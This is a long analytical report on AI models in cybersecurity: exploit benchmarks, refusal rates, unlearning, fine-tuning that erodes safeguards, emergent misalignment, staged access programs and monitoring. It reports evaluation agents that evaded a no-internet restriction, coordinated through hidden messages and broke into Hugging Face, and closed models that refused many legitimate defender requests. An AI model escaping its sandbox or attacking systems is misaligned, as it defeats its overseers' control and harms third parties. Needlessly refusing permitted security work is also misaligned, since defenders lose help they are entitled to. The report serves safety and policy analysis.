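| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and can be reached | An overlong folder name that crashes the text editor Notepad++ | An expert exploit developer, after major new research |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | A flaw in the Chrome browser that might corrupt memory in a useful way | A seasoned vulnerability researcher |
| 3 | A powerful, reusable capability, short of the final goal | Making a server send requests to a company's internal services | An experienced offensive security engineer |
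| 4 | The attack itself, or the attack after swapping in a different command or file name | Running any command on a server through a badly checked input | Nearly anyone |

Three security experts rated every proof of concept. Any two experts gave a proof of concept the same level only 52.5% of the time, but agreed 82.4% of the time on whether it belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale.

Saebo and colleagues then asked two open-weight general models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits, once with a working proof of concept in the workspace and once without. Each attempt had a budget of five million tokens.

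| Level | Tasks | DeepSeek without | DeepSeek with | MiMo without | MiMo with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

At these two levels, the models also typically used far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept. Saebo and colleagues place the jump in usefulness between levels 2 and 3. Level 1 had 12 tasks and level 2 had 13. The researchers had added nine of the level 1 tasks for this experiment, and the models exploited none of those nine.

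The level 4 result is close to true by definition, since a level 4 proof of concept is the attack or needs only trivial changes to become it. The level 3 result is more informative. MiMo's gain of seven tasks out of 24 looks real, but DeepSeek's gain of three could easily be luck. Both models completed around half of these tasks with no help, so the proof of concept often saved them work they could have done anyway.

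A smaller experiment points the same way. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI general model, worked through 50 of the programs, first analyzing the flaw, then demonstrating and exploiting it. The exploit stage took an average of 5.3 turns when the model kept its earlier work in memory, compared with 15.2 when it started fresh. Its success rate on the riskier requests was also six percentage points higher with the earlier work in memory, though this was a single run.

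These experiments show that defensive outputs can help an attack. Even if the developer of a small specialist model keeps exploit writing out of it, an attacker could still feed its findings to an open-weight general model that writes exploits well. The experiments don't show that defensive training creates offensive skill, because nobody trained the models in between.

The scale suggests a workable limit for a specialist model, which is to stop at level 1, a crash. Defenders often need only a crash to confirm a memory error, and a crash alone did little to help the two attacking models. Such a specialist would let defenders filter out most false alarms but leave attackers far from a working exploit. The limit fails for flaws like Lunary's, where even the smallest demonstration is the attack. In the benchmark, 193 of the 430 proofs of concept were at level 4 and only 99 at level 1. The proportions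 at each level in ordinary software are unknown, because nearly a third of the benchmark's tasks came from a public archive of exploits.

### Taking offensive skill out

Developers have tried to make a finished model forget, which researchers call *unlearning*. In a simple version, training adjusts the model to minimize

(error on material to keep) − λ × (error on material to forget)

so the model tries to stay accurate on the first set and become wrong on the second. The number λ sets how hard training pushes toward forgetting. A high value risks damaging whatever the two sets have in common, and for security that is a lot.

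Much of this work uses WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to do badly on WMDP's offensive security questions and well on questions about ordinary computing. The model's scores fell sharply on the offensive questions but barely fell on general knowledge and ordinary computing.

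The test doesn't establish the separation the strategy needs. A model can fail a quiz about exploits and still work one out from the code in front of it. The questions about ordinary computing also don't test whether the model can still find overflows and write correct patches, which a defender would want to know.

Unlearning may also hide knowledge without deleting it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that researchers mostly check whether a model stops giving the unwanted answers, while attacks on such models show that the knowledge is still in the parameters. It concludes that the field can't currently certify that any deployed method removes the knowledge. Hiding it may be enough for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but is poor protection for an open-weight specialist, because an attacker who has the parameters can look for the knowledge there.

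Filtering the training data avoids that problem, since a model can't output exploit examples it wasn't trained on. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that filtering doesn't address the main source of risk. They write that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, which a model can do even for software that wasn't in its training data. An agent can also read about attack techniques while it works.

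This argument is not based on an experiment, and it probably goes too far. The FreeBSD exploit used a known technique, chaining fragments of existing code, and a model that had not seen the technique in training would have had to invent it or look it up. Filtering training data could therefore slow a model down, especially a small one without internet access. But the filter would have to distinguish material that helps attackers from material that helps defenders. Cisco deliberately collected public vulnerability records for its small specialist model, and a filter that removed them would have discarded some of the most useful material.

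Anthropic tried to reduce offensive skill in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released a week after Mythos Preview. In the release announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method, how well it worked or any loss of defensive ability.

Outside evidence allows only a guess. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes Opus 4.7's cyber results as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering, and such gains usually bring cyber gains, so a flat result might mean that the effort held the skill back a little. Detection doesn't seem to have suffered much, since Opus 4.7 caught nearly as many flaws as the best model in SuperIntel's test. Repair looks worse, since Opus 4.7 made by far the fewest repairs of the three models that Heldt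 and colleagues tested on known flaws. It was also much better at attack than at repair, the reverse of what Anthropic presumably wanted. Without Opus 4.6's results on the same 209 flaws, nobody can tell whether the training contributed to this pattern.

### Defensive work that gives attackers less

Finding flaws is the hardest defensive job to separate from attack, because attackers and defenders both start with it. Other defensive jobs overlap less with attack.

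One is *alert triage*, deciding which of the many alarms on a company's network deserve a person's attention. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft system already in use that sorts incidents, recommends responses and retrieves similar past cases. An attacker might use such a system to learn which activity gets ignored, but it wouldn't give them access to any network.

Writing detection rules requires knowing what attacks look like from the outside, which is easier to learn than how to carry one out. Microsoft's CTI-REALM, the only benchmark in Epoch AI's index that is explicitly about defense, tests this skill. In it, a model reads reports on how attackers behave and writes rules that detect that behavior in a company's logs. Attackers could still test their methods against the rules, as they already do with antivirus software.

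Zhuo and colleagues want organizations to keep offensive and defensive agents separate. Offensive agents would stay inside closed test networks, where they find and confirm flaws. Developers would use the results to produce suggested patches, to create tests that fail if an old flaw returns, and to train defensive agents for public release. The patches and tests seem fairly safe to share once users have had time to update. It is less clear that the defensive agents would be safe to release, because Zhuo and colleagues expect them to be good at working out the root cause of a flaw, and they argue against filtering on the grounds that attack skill grows out of this kind of reasoning.

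*Formal verification* may separate defensive skill from offensive skill most cleanly. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory, in a form a computer can check step by step. It used to be far too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

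A finished proof helps the defender and gives an attacker almost nothing to use. It also avoids the problem of incomplete patches, because it covers every input within its scope, not just the ones somebody tested. That scope can be narrow. For example, one of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw.

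Attackers can gain more from the process of writing a proof than from the finished proof. A proof may fail because the software has a real flaw, and Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries before it could finish. Anyone with a similar model could run the same process on software that its owners haven't checked, and not disclose the flaws they find.

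## Whether specialization reduces misuse

Whether specialized models help attackers less than general models do depends on how good each model is at attack, whether attackers can get access to it and get it to help, and whether anyone can see how they use it. A much weaker model could do more damage overall if anyone can download it and use it unmonitored.

### Four factors in misuse

For one attacker planning one attack, the expected harm from a model is roughly

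P(reach) × P(comply) × P(succeed) × harm

P(reach) is the chance that the attacker can use the model. P(comply) is the chance that the request then gets past the safeguard filter and the model's training. P(succeed) is the chance that the attack works once the model helps. Harm is the damage a successful attack would cause. The numbers below are invented, but they show which factors each arrangement relies on.

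| | Filtered general model | Tuned variant for vetted users | Downloadable small specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Compliance | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| Success | 60% | 65% | 5% |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Expected harm | $10,800 | $6,175 | $10,000 |

A filter reduces misuse of a general model by making it less likely to comply with harmful requests. A variant tuned for security work gives up that protection, so its developer vets users to keep attackers from getting access. Anyone can download a small specialized model and retrain it to comply, so it is safe only if attacks made with it usually fail or do little damage.

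The ranking is sensitive to how many attackers get past the vetting. If three in a hundred do instead of one, the tuned variant's expected harm rises to about $18,500, the highest of the three.

The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. An attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of fifty would get through is 64%. A provider can close the account after a few suspicious requests, but the developer of a downloaded model can't cut off the user's access.

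The attackers who get past a barrier may be the most dangerous. A state-backed group is more likely than a teenager to steal an approved customer's login, and it can do more with the model. Multiplying the average chance of gaining access by the average harm therefore understates the risk from a restricted model.

### How ten models handled safe and risky requests

CyberDualEval, the benchmark of 430 vulnerable programs, measures compliance and success. For each program, Saebo and colleagues asked separately for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept, and an exploit. They counted all 430 analyses as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept in the lower half of their weaponization scale, which give an attacker little help. They counted the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky.

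The tests covered seven closed models, which users can reach only through a provider, and three open-weight models. None was a small specialist model or a tuned variant. The results therefore describe the filtered general models that most defenders have and the open-weight general models that attackers can download.

For 162 of the risky requests, Saebo and colleagues could also check automatically whether the answer worked.

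| Model | Low-risk PoCs refused (of 157) | High-risk PoCs refused (of 273) | Risky requests completed successfully (of 162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 157 | 273 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 146 | 207 | 35 (21.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 35 | 67 (41.4%) |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (all open-weight) | at most 10 | at most 10 | 96–103 (59–64%) |

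Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. They refused all proofs of concept, which explains part of this, because low-risk proofs of concept make up 27% of the safe requests. Opus 5.5, at 62%, must also have refused nearly half the safe requests that only asked it to analyze a flaw. The 62% probably overstates what a user would lose, because when the filter stops a request to Opus 5.5, the provider passes it to the weaker Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues counted this as a refusal without checking whether Opus 5 helped.

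To sum up each model's judgment in one number, they defined

refusal quality = (share of safe requests accepted) + (share of risky requests refused) − 1

A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A simple rule that accepts every analysis and refuses everything else accepts 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuses all the risky ones, for a score of 0.733. The best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It behaved almost exactly like the rule, except that it refused five analyses.

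The most careful models sorted requests by type and paid little or no attention to how much a particular proof of concept would help an attacker. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the low-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the high-risk ones. This may be because many low-risk proofs of concept crash a program by corrupting its memory, which sounds alarming, while some of the most dangerous ones only put an unexpected command into a web request. A perfect score isn't realistic, because the experts sometimes disagreed about which half of the scale a proof of concept belonged in.

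Refusing a defender and helping an attacker also lower the refusal quality score equally. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same (0.555 and 0.554), but Sol completed none of the risky requests that could be checked, while Opus 4.8 completed 35. Someone worried mainly about attacks would much prefer Sol.

Each open-weight model refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests. These models also completed the most safe requests, 62% to 68% of those that could be checked, mostly because they rarely refused. Opus 5.5 completed fewer overall but succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it accepted.

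A small specialist model that can analyze flaws but can't write exploits would have much the same limits as GPT-6 Astra, except that users couldn't get around them by rewording a request, because the model would lack the ability rather than refuse. But if the specialist also couldn't write a crashing input, defenders would lose the 157 low-risk demonstrations, which they need to filter out false alarms.

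Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once and checked only the answers they could verify reliably, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between zero successes and about a hundred is far too large for either problem to explain.

### Where the refusals come from

Provider filters, including switches to a weaker model, accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, or 99.5%. The other 28 came from the models themselves. MiMo's ten refusals also came from a filter, run by the company hosting it, so someone who downloaded MiMo wouldn't encounter them.

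Despite the 99.5% figure, the models might still have refused some requests without the filters. GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped 863 of its 865 refused requests before the model could decline them. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced requests even without its filter, so a model's training can produce many refusals too.

The Opus 4.8 results are better evidence of what happens when a filter is slow to react. The model never declined a request itself, and it was usually still working on the task when the filter stopped it, after about 247,000 tokens on average. The isolated test environment may have made the work look harmless, so Opus 4.8 might be more cautious elsewhere.

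A late refusal can also fail to prevent misuse. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. Newer filters act much sooner. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of about 367,000 tokens before a refusal, compared with about 1,500 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Filters also have trouble with claims about who is asking. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 tasks on five models with a short explanation of the user's purpose, such as coursework or authorized testing. Three models hardly changed. Opus 5.5's acceptance of safe requests fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%, depending on the explanation, and GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal of risky ones fell from 55% to between 21% and 51%. An attacker can make these claims as easily as a defender, so they are useful only if someone checks them, for example by vetting users.

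Most of the protection in these tests therefore runs on the provider's servers, and would be lost if the developer released the model's parameters or someone stole them.

### What security training does to safeguards

A downloadable specialist model has only the refusals it learned in training, and security training can unintentionally weaken them. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) tested this with 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses, which describe attacks such as malware and phishing step by step but leave out working harmful code. Fine-tuning on these pairs made open models better at security tasks but much less safe. Across the seven models tested, one of the larger drops was on *prompt injection*, in which someone slips a model instructions that it shouldn't follow. A safety score for this fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is best.

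ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) used the same data with a different set of tests in a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*. They fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion parameters and ran 14,395 test cases. They then trained fresh copies on a version of the data reworded so that each answer kept its technical content but added warnings about misuse, legal limits and an explanation of the defensive purpose. The table gives failure rates for one of the models, Mistral 7B.

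| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original security data | Reworded security data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Disclosing sensitive information | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Rewording the data brought failures below their original level on almost every test. The exception was misinformation, where failures stayed somewhat above that level in all four models.

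The results with reworded data suggest that a developer can teach a model security material without making it less safe. ElZemity and colleagues also say that the method preserves technical usefulness, but they present results only for safety and running time. A developer would also want to know whether models trained on the reworded data find as many flaws and explain attacks equally well.

Among these failures, falling for prompt injection mainly endangers the defender who relies on the model, rather than helping an attacker who uses it directly. Security tools constantly read text that attackers wrote, such as emails, logs and malware, and an attacker could plant instructions there. The four factors don't cover this risk, because the attacker doesn't need access to the defender's model.

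Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning as removing a model's safety features even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They believe most well-meaning developers don't know this. Neither security study trained a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary text, so the studies can't show how much of the damage came from the attack descriptions in their data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

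A developer can also try to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to transfer the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests into the parameters of its fine-tuned version. This is useful for a bank or hospital that wants a safe specialized model for its own staff.

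Training a downloadable specialist model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't stop somebody who wants to remove the refusals. OpenAI found that further training could remove nearly all the refusals from its open-weight model gpt-oss with little loss of ability (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Refusals would therefore slow casual misuse at best, and safety against serious attackers has to come from limits on the model's abilities.

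### When insecure code changes a model's behavior

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves toward its users. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help and the example answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as recommending dangerous activities to a bored user, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

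Security models train on a lot of flawed code, but two comparison models make the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code less worrying for them. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with a user who openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues think the model learns from the intent its training answers imply, and that hiding a flaw from a trusting user implies bad intent in a way that meeting an open request doesn't.

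A model like VulnLLM-R learns to point out flaws, so its training is much closer to the harmless comparison in the insecure-code experiment. Training a model to write exploits on request might be harmless in this respect too, but that is a guess based on an experiment about insecure code. The danger is greater if a developer trains a model on a lot of code without noticing that many of the answers contain flaws.

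Betley and colleagues also found that misaligned answers became more common when they asked for replies formatted as code. Some models that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers in this format. Much of a security assistant's output is code, so a developer who tests it only in conversation could miss the problem.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, and models trained to stop refusing didn't become broadly misaligned. A misaligned specialist model could therefore score well on a test that only counts refusals.

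### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, including the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Its agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around that restriction, left messages for one another on an internal server, and went looking for solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

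An internal research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents apparently kept trying riskier approaches to tasks they couldn't solve, and some of those tasks may have no solution.

Nobody asked for this attack, so it was not misuse in the usual sense. Limiting who can use a model and filtering requests would not have prevented it, because the user was the developer and had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the decision to turn off safeguards and the failure to isolate the test properly, and they reject the popular description of models that went rogue. The same point applies to tuned variants, which vetted users run with few refusals and may connect to real networks.

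The response to the attack shows how filters can hinder defenders. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorted its security alerts. It then needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its team first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

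The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

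Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, so it has an interest in this advice. But CyberDualEval found the same kind of obstruction in a controlled test, and a responder has no time during an attack to keep retrying requests that a filter blocks. A tuned variant might have processed the logs if Hugging Face already had approval to use it.

The incident is weaker evidence for small specialists. GLM-5.2 is a large general model, and it was useful because the team could run it without a provider's filter. A small specialist can also be run without one, on much less hardware. But most small specialists have been tested on judging whether a single function contains a flaw, which is a different task from piecing together a long attack from thousands of events.

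### When attackers already have something better

People usually defend releasing a small specialist model by arguing that attackers can already download a stronger one. The relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds to what would happen without it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open-weight general model always complies with an attacker's requests, and that the attacks succeed 40% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage when they do. The model's expected harm is then $200,000 per attacker, compared with $10,000 for the small specialist in the earlier example. An attacker who could use either model, but only one, would choose the general model, so releasing the specialist would add no expected harm.

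Tests of open-weight models make this argument plausible. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 350 times as many as Foundation-Sec-8B, so it would be surprising if the smaller, specialized model could do as well.

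The closed models ran without their filters in that assessment, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same help from them. With the filters on, five of the seven closed models in CyberDualEval completed no risky requests, while the open-weight ones completed around 60%. An attacker without special access may therefore already be better off with an open-weight model than with a stronger closed one.

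Access to a tuned variant should still be controlled carefully. In the government assessment, Kimi K3 couldn't use any of 41 browser flaws to run its own code, while the most capable closed models did so with 20 of them on average. An attacker who gets hold of a closed model without its safeguards therefore gains abilities that free models can't yet provide. In the invented example, an attacker who gets past the vetting could expect to cause $617,500 of damage with the tuned variant, compared with $200,000 with the open-weight model. That difference should shrink, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

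For small specialist models, the argument's weakest assumption is that every attacker can use the strongest open model. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware than most people own. An attacker could rent it from a hosting company, but the company might keep records or add a filter, as MiMo's host did. An eight-billion-parameter specialist can run on a good home computer, without a host monitoring its use. For an attacker with that setup, the specialist should be compared with the best general model that runs on the same machine. That general model may still be a strong alternative, since GPT-OSS-20b runs on a single consumer graphics card and spotted the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the right function.

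An attacker can also pass a specialist's findings to a general model that writes exploits. A specialist that searches code more cheaply or raises fewer false alarms would then add to the harm. Comparing how well each model completes attacks on its own would not measure that added harm.

The argument can also justify a large increase in risk if it is repeated many times. Each developer can point out that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, and that model then becomes the next developer's baseline. This is more of a problem for the strongest open-weight general models, which set the baseline, than for small specialists, which are usually well below it.

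Defenders can also download strong general models, so if a free general model makes a specialist's added risk negligible, it may make the specialist's added benefit negligible too. Releasing a specialist makes sense when it improves on the available general models more at defense than at attack, perhaps by raising fewer false alarms on hardware that a hospital can afford. Developers could check this before release by removing refusals from the specialist and a general model of the same size, giving both equally good scaffolds, and comparing their performance on the same safe and risky requests.

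## How staged access for defenders works

A tuned variant and a general model without its usual safeguard filter both refuse little, so their safety depends on who can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI run programs that vet defenders and relax the safeguards for those who pass. Many defenders want to join because models keep refusing their requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August.

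### From a closed group to open applications

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Other organizations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

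On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 members to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access. Anthropic already had a separate Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on its less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. In October, it added Mythos models to that program, divided the program into three tiers and moved Glasswing members into the highest.

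OpenAI took applications from individuals almost from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program opened in February with an automated identity check, and a limited set of organizations could get more permissive models. In August OpenAI divided the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

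### What an applicant goes through

Suppose a freelance researcher applies for Daybreak Blue, while a small company that tests clients' networks applies for Anthropic's middle tier, Red Team Access. (A *red team* attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.)

Applicants have to prove who they are. OpenAI's check uses a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Anthropic asks individuals for the physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator can submit its application.

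These checks stop anonymous users and make it harder for a banned user to return with a new email address. But they can't detect bad intentions in someone with genuine papers. The testing company therefore has to show a record of real work as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several accreditations that would be enough. A small company without one needs all of these:

- a business registration at least a year old
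- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A criminal would struggle to fake all four in a hurry. A state-backed group could set up a front company and wait a year.

Next, applicants declare what they will use the model for. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires companies with their own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These rules limit what honest users do and give the provider grounds to remove users who break them, but the provider can't use them to check whether a particular server belongs to the user.

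Both companies also restrict work for clients, which stops a member from passing access to someone who would fail the checks. The testing company needs a second approval from Anthropic for each service it sells. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work that they have reviewed. OpenAI bars client-facing use of Daybreak and directs companies that want it to a partner program.

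The tier then limits how much harm one wrongly admitted user can do. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, allows users to analyze malware and confirm that a flaw is real, but not to develop exploits. That limit is hard to enforce for flaws like Lunary's, where a proof of concept is already an attack, so a user allowed to confirm the flaw can also exploit it.

Honest users face limits too. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it) and mass destruction of data. It warns members that its filters may still block permitted work.

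### Protecting the account

An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to steal an approved user's account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. It also turns off passwords and text-message codes, so an attacker can't trick the user into typing them on a fake website. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

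Programs usually log in with an API key, a long secret code that works like a password. Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key is useful for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier. By default, OpenAI accepts programs' requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*).

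For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks, devices the organization controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. The organization attests that it has these measures in place, so a careless or dishonest applicant could overstate them. The measures also do not stop an employee with a clean record from misusing the model.

The risk that an attacker will gain access to an account grows with the number of users. Suppose each account has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised (an invented figure). The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is then about 10% with 1,000 accounts and 63% with 10,000. Anthropic limits each organization to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in the highest tier, Specialized Access, but sets no default limit for Defense Access.

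### Monitoring, and what it costs in privacy

Monitoring is the main protection against users who pass the earlier checks and then misuse the model. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and Anthropic's program requires by default that people can review the flags. According to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI made the model check in more often when a user requests high-risk actions. The company also monitors the model itself for rule-breaking.

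Monitoring may be too slow to prevent an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the Zero Energy network in about 15 hours, so someone who reviewed the flagged activity the next day could be too late.

Oversight also requires data. Many companies want *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers, so it has little to examine when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Organizations that already had an exemption can keep it, so the program has less oversight of some members than of others.

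OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. A project that has zero data retention must set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's infrastructure. That could resolve much of the conflict between zero data retention and monitoring, though the provider would have to trust that the customer hadn't tampered with the records.

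Defenders' prompts may contain source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so a provider that stores many customers' prompts becomes an attractive target.

They also worry about how the provider will use their data. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

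### Two designs for relaxing safeguards

| Tier | Models | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | General models: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations; identity check; secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | The same | Authorized attack tests, exploit development | Organizations only; evidence of security work; background checks; up to 75 users |
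| Anthropic: Specialized Access | The same | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only; review with the US government; managed devices; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | General models: fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; usually standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and later models | Code review, sorting flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organizations; identity check; hardware key for individuals |
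| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; tuned variant GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Authorized attack tests, exploit development, advanced vulnerability research | Organizations only, with rare exceptions; stronger verification |

Anthropic uses the same general models in every tier and changes only the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to the general public. OpenAI also relaxes safeguards on general models, but in Daybreak Red it adds models that it has trained further for security.

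The difference may come from what causes each company's models to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol is trained to refuse advanced requests, so it still refuses them when its filter is removed. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in CyberDualEval all came from its filter. If other Claude models behave similarly, Anthropic can permit exploit development by adjusting the filter for an approved account.

Anthropic's approach lets it offer defenders a new general model without first training a security version, but it makes the public version depend more heavily on the filter. OpenAI's approach leaves some protection inside the general model, but it involves extra training and a delay, which was two months for GPT-6 Cyber.

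A Blue user usually has to choose between OpenAI's newest general models with standard safeguards and older models that refuse less. The exceptions are Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, on which a Blue user can get fewer refusals if their organization also has Red approval. That helps a large security department, but not a freelancer, who can't apply for Red.

In September, Google also staged access to its general model Gemini 4 Argon, giving it to vetted defenders first, Riley reports. Microsoft is both a Glasswing member and a distributor, and customers of its Foundry cloud service can apply for all three of Anthropic's tiers.

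### Giving defenders the results without the model

A provider can also let defenders benefit from a model they can't instruct directly. Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 since August to scan customers' code. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic argues that this carries much less risk than direct access because a user can't steer the model toward writing an exploit.

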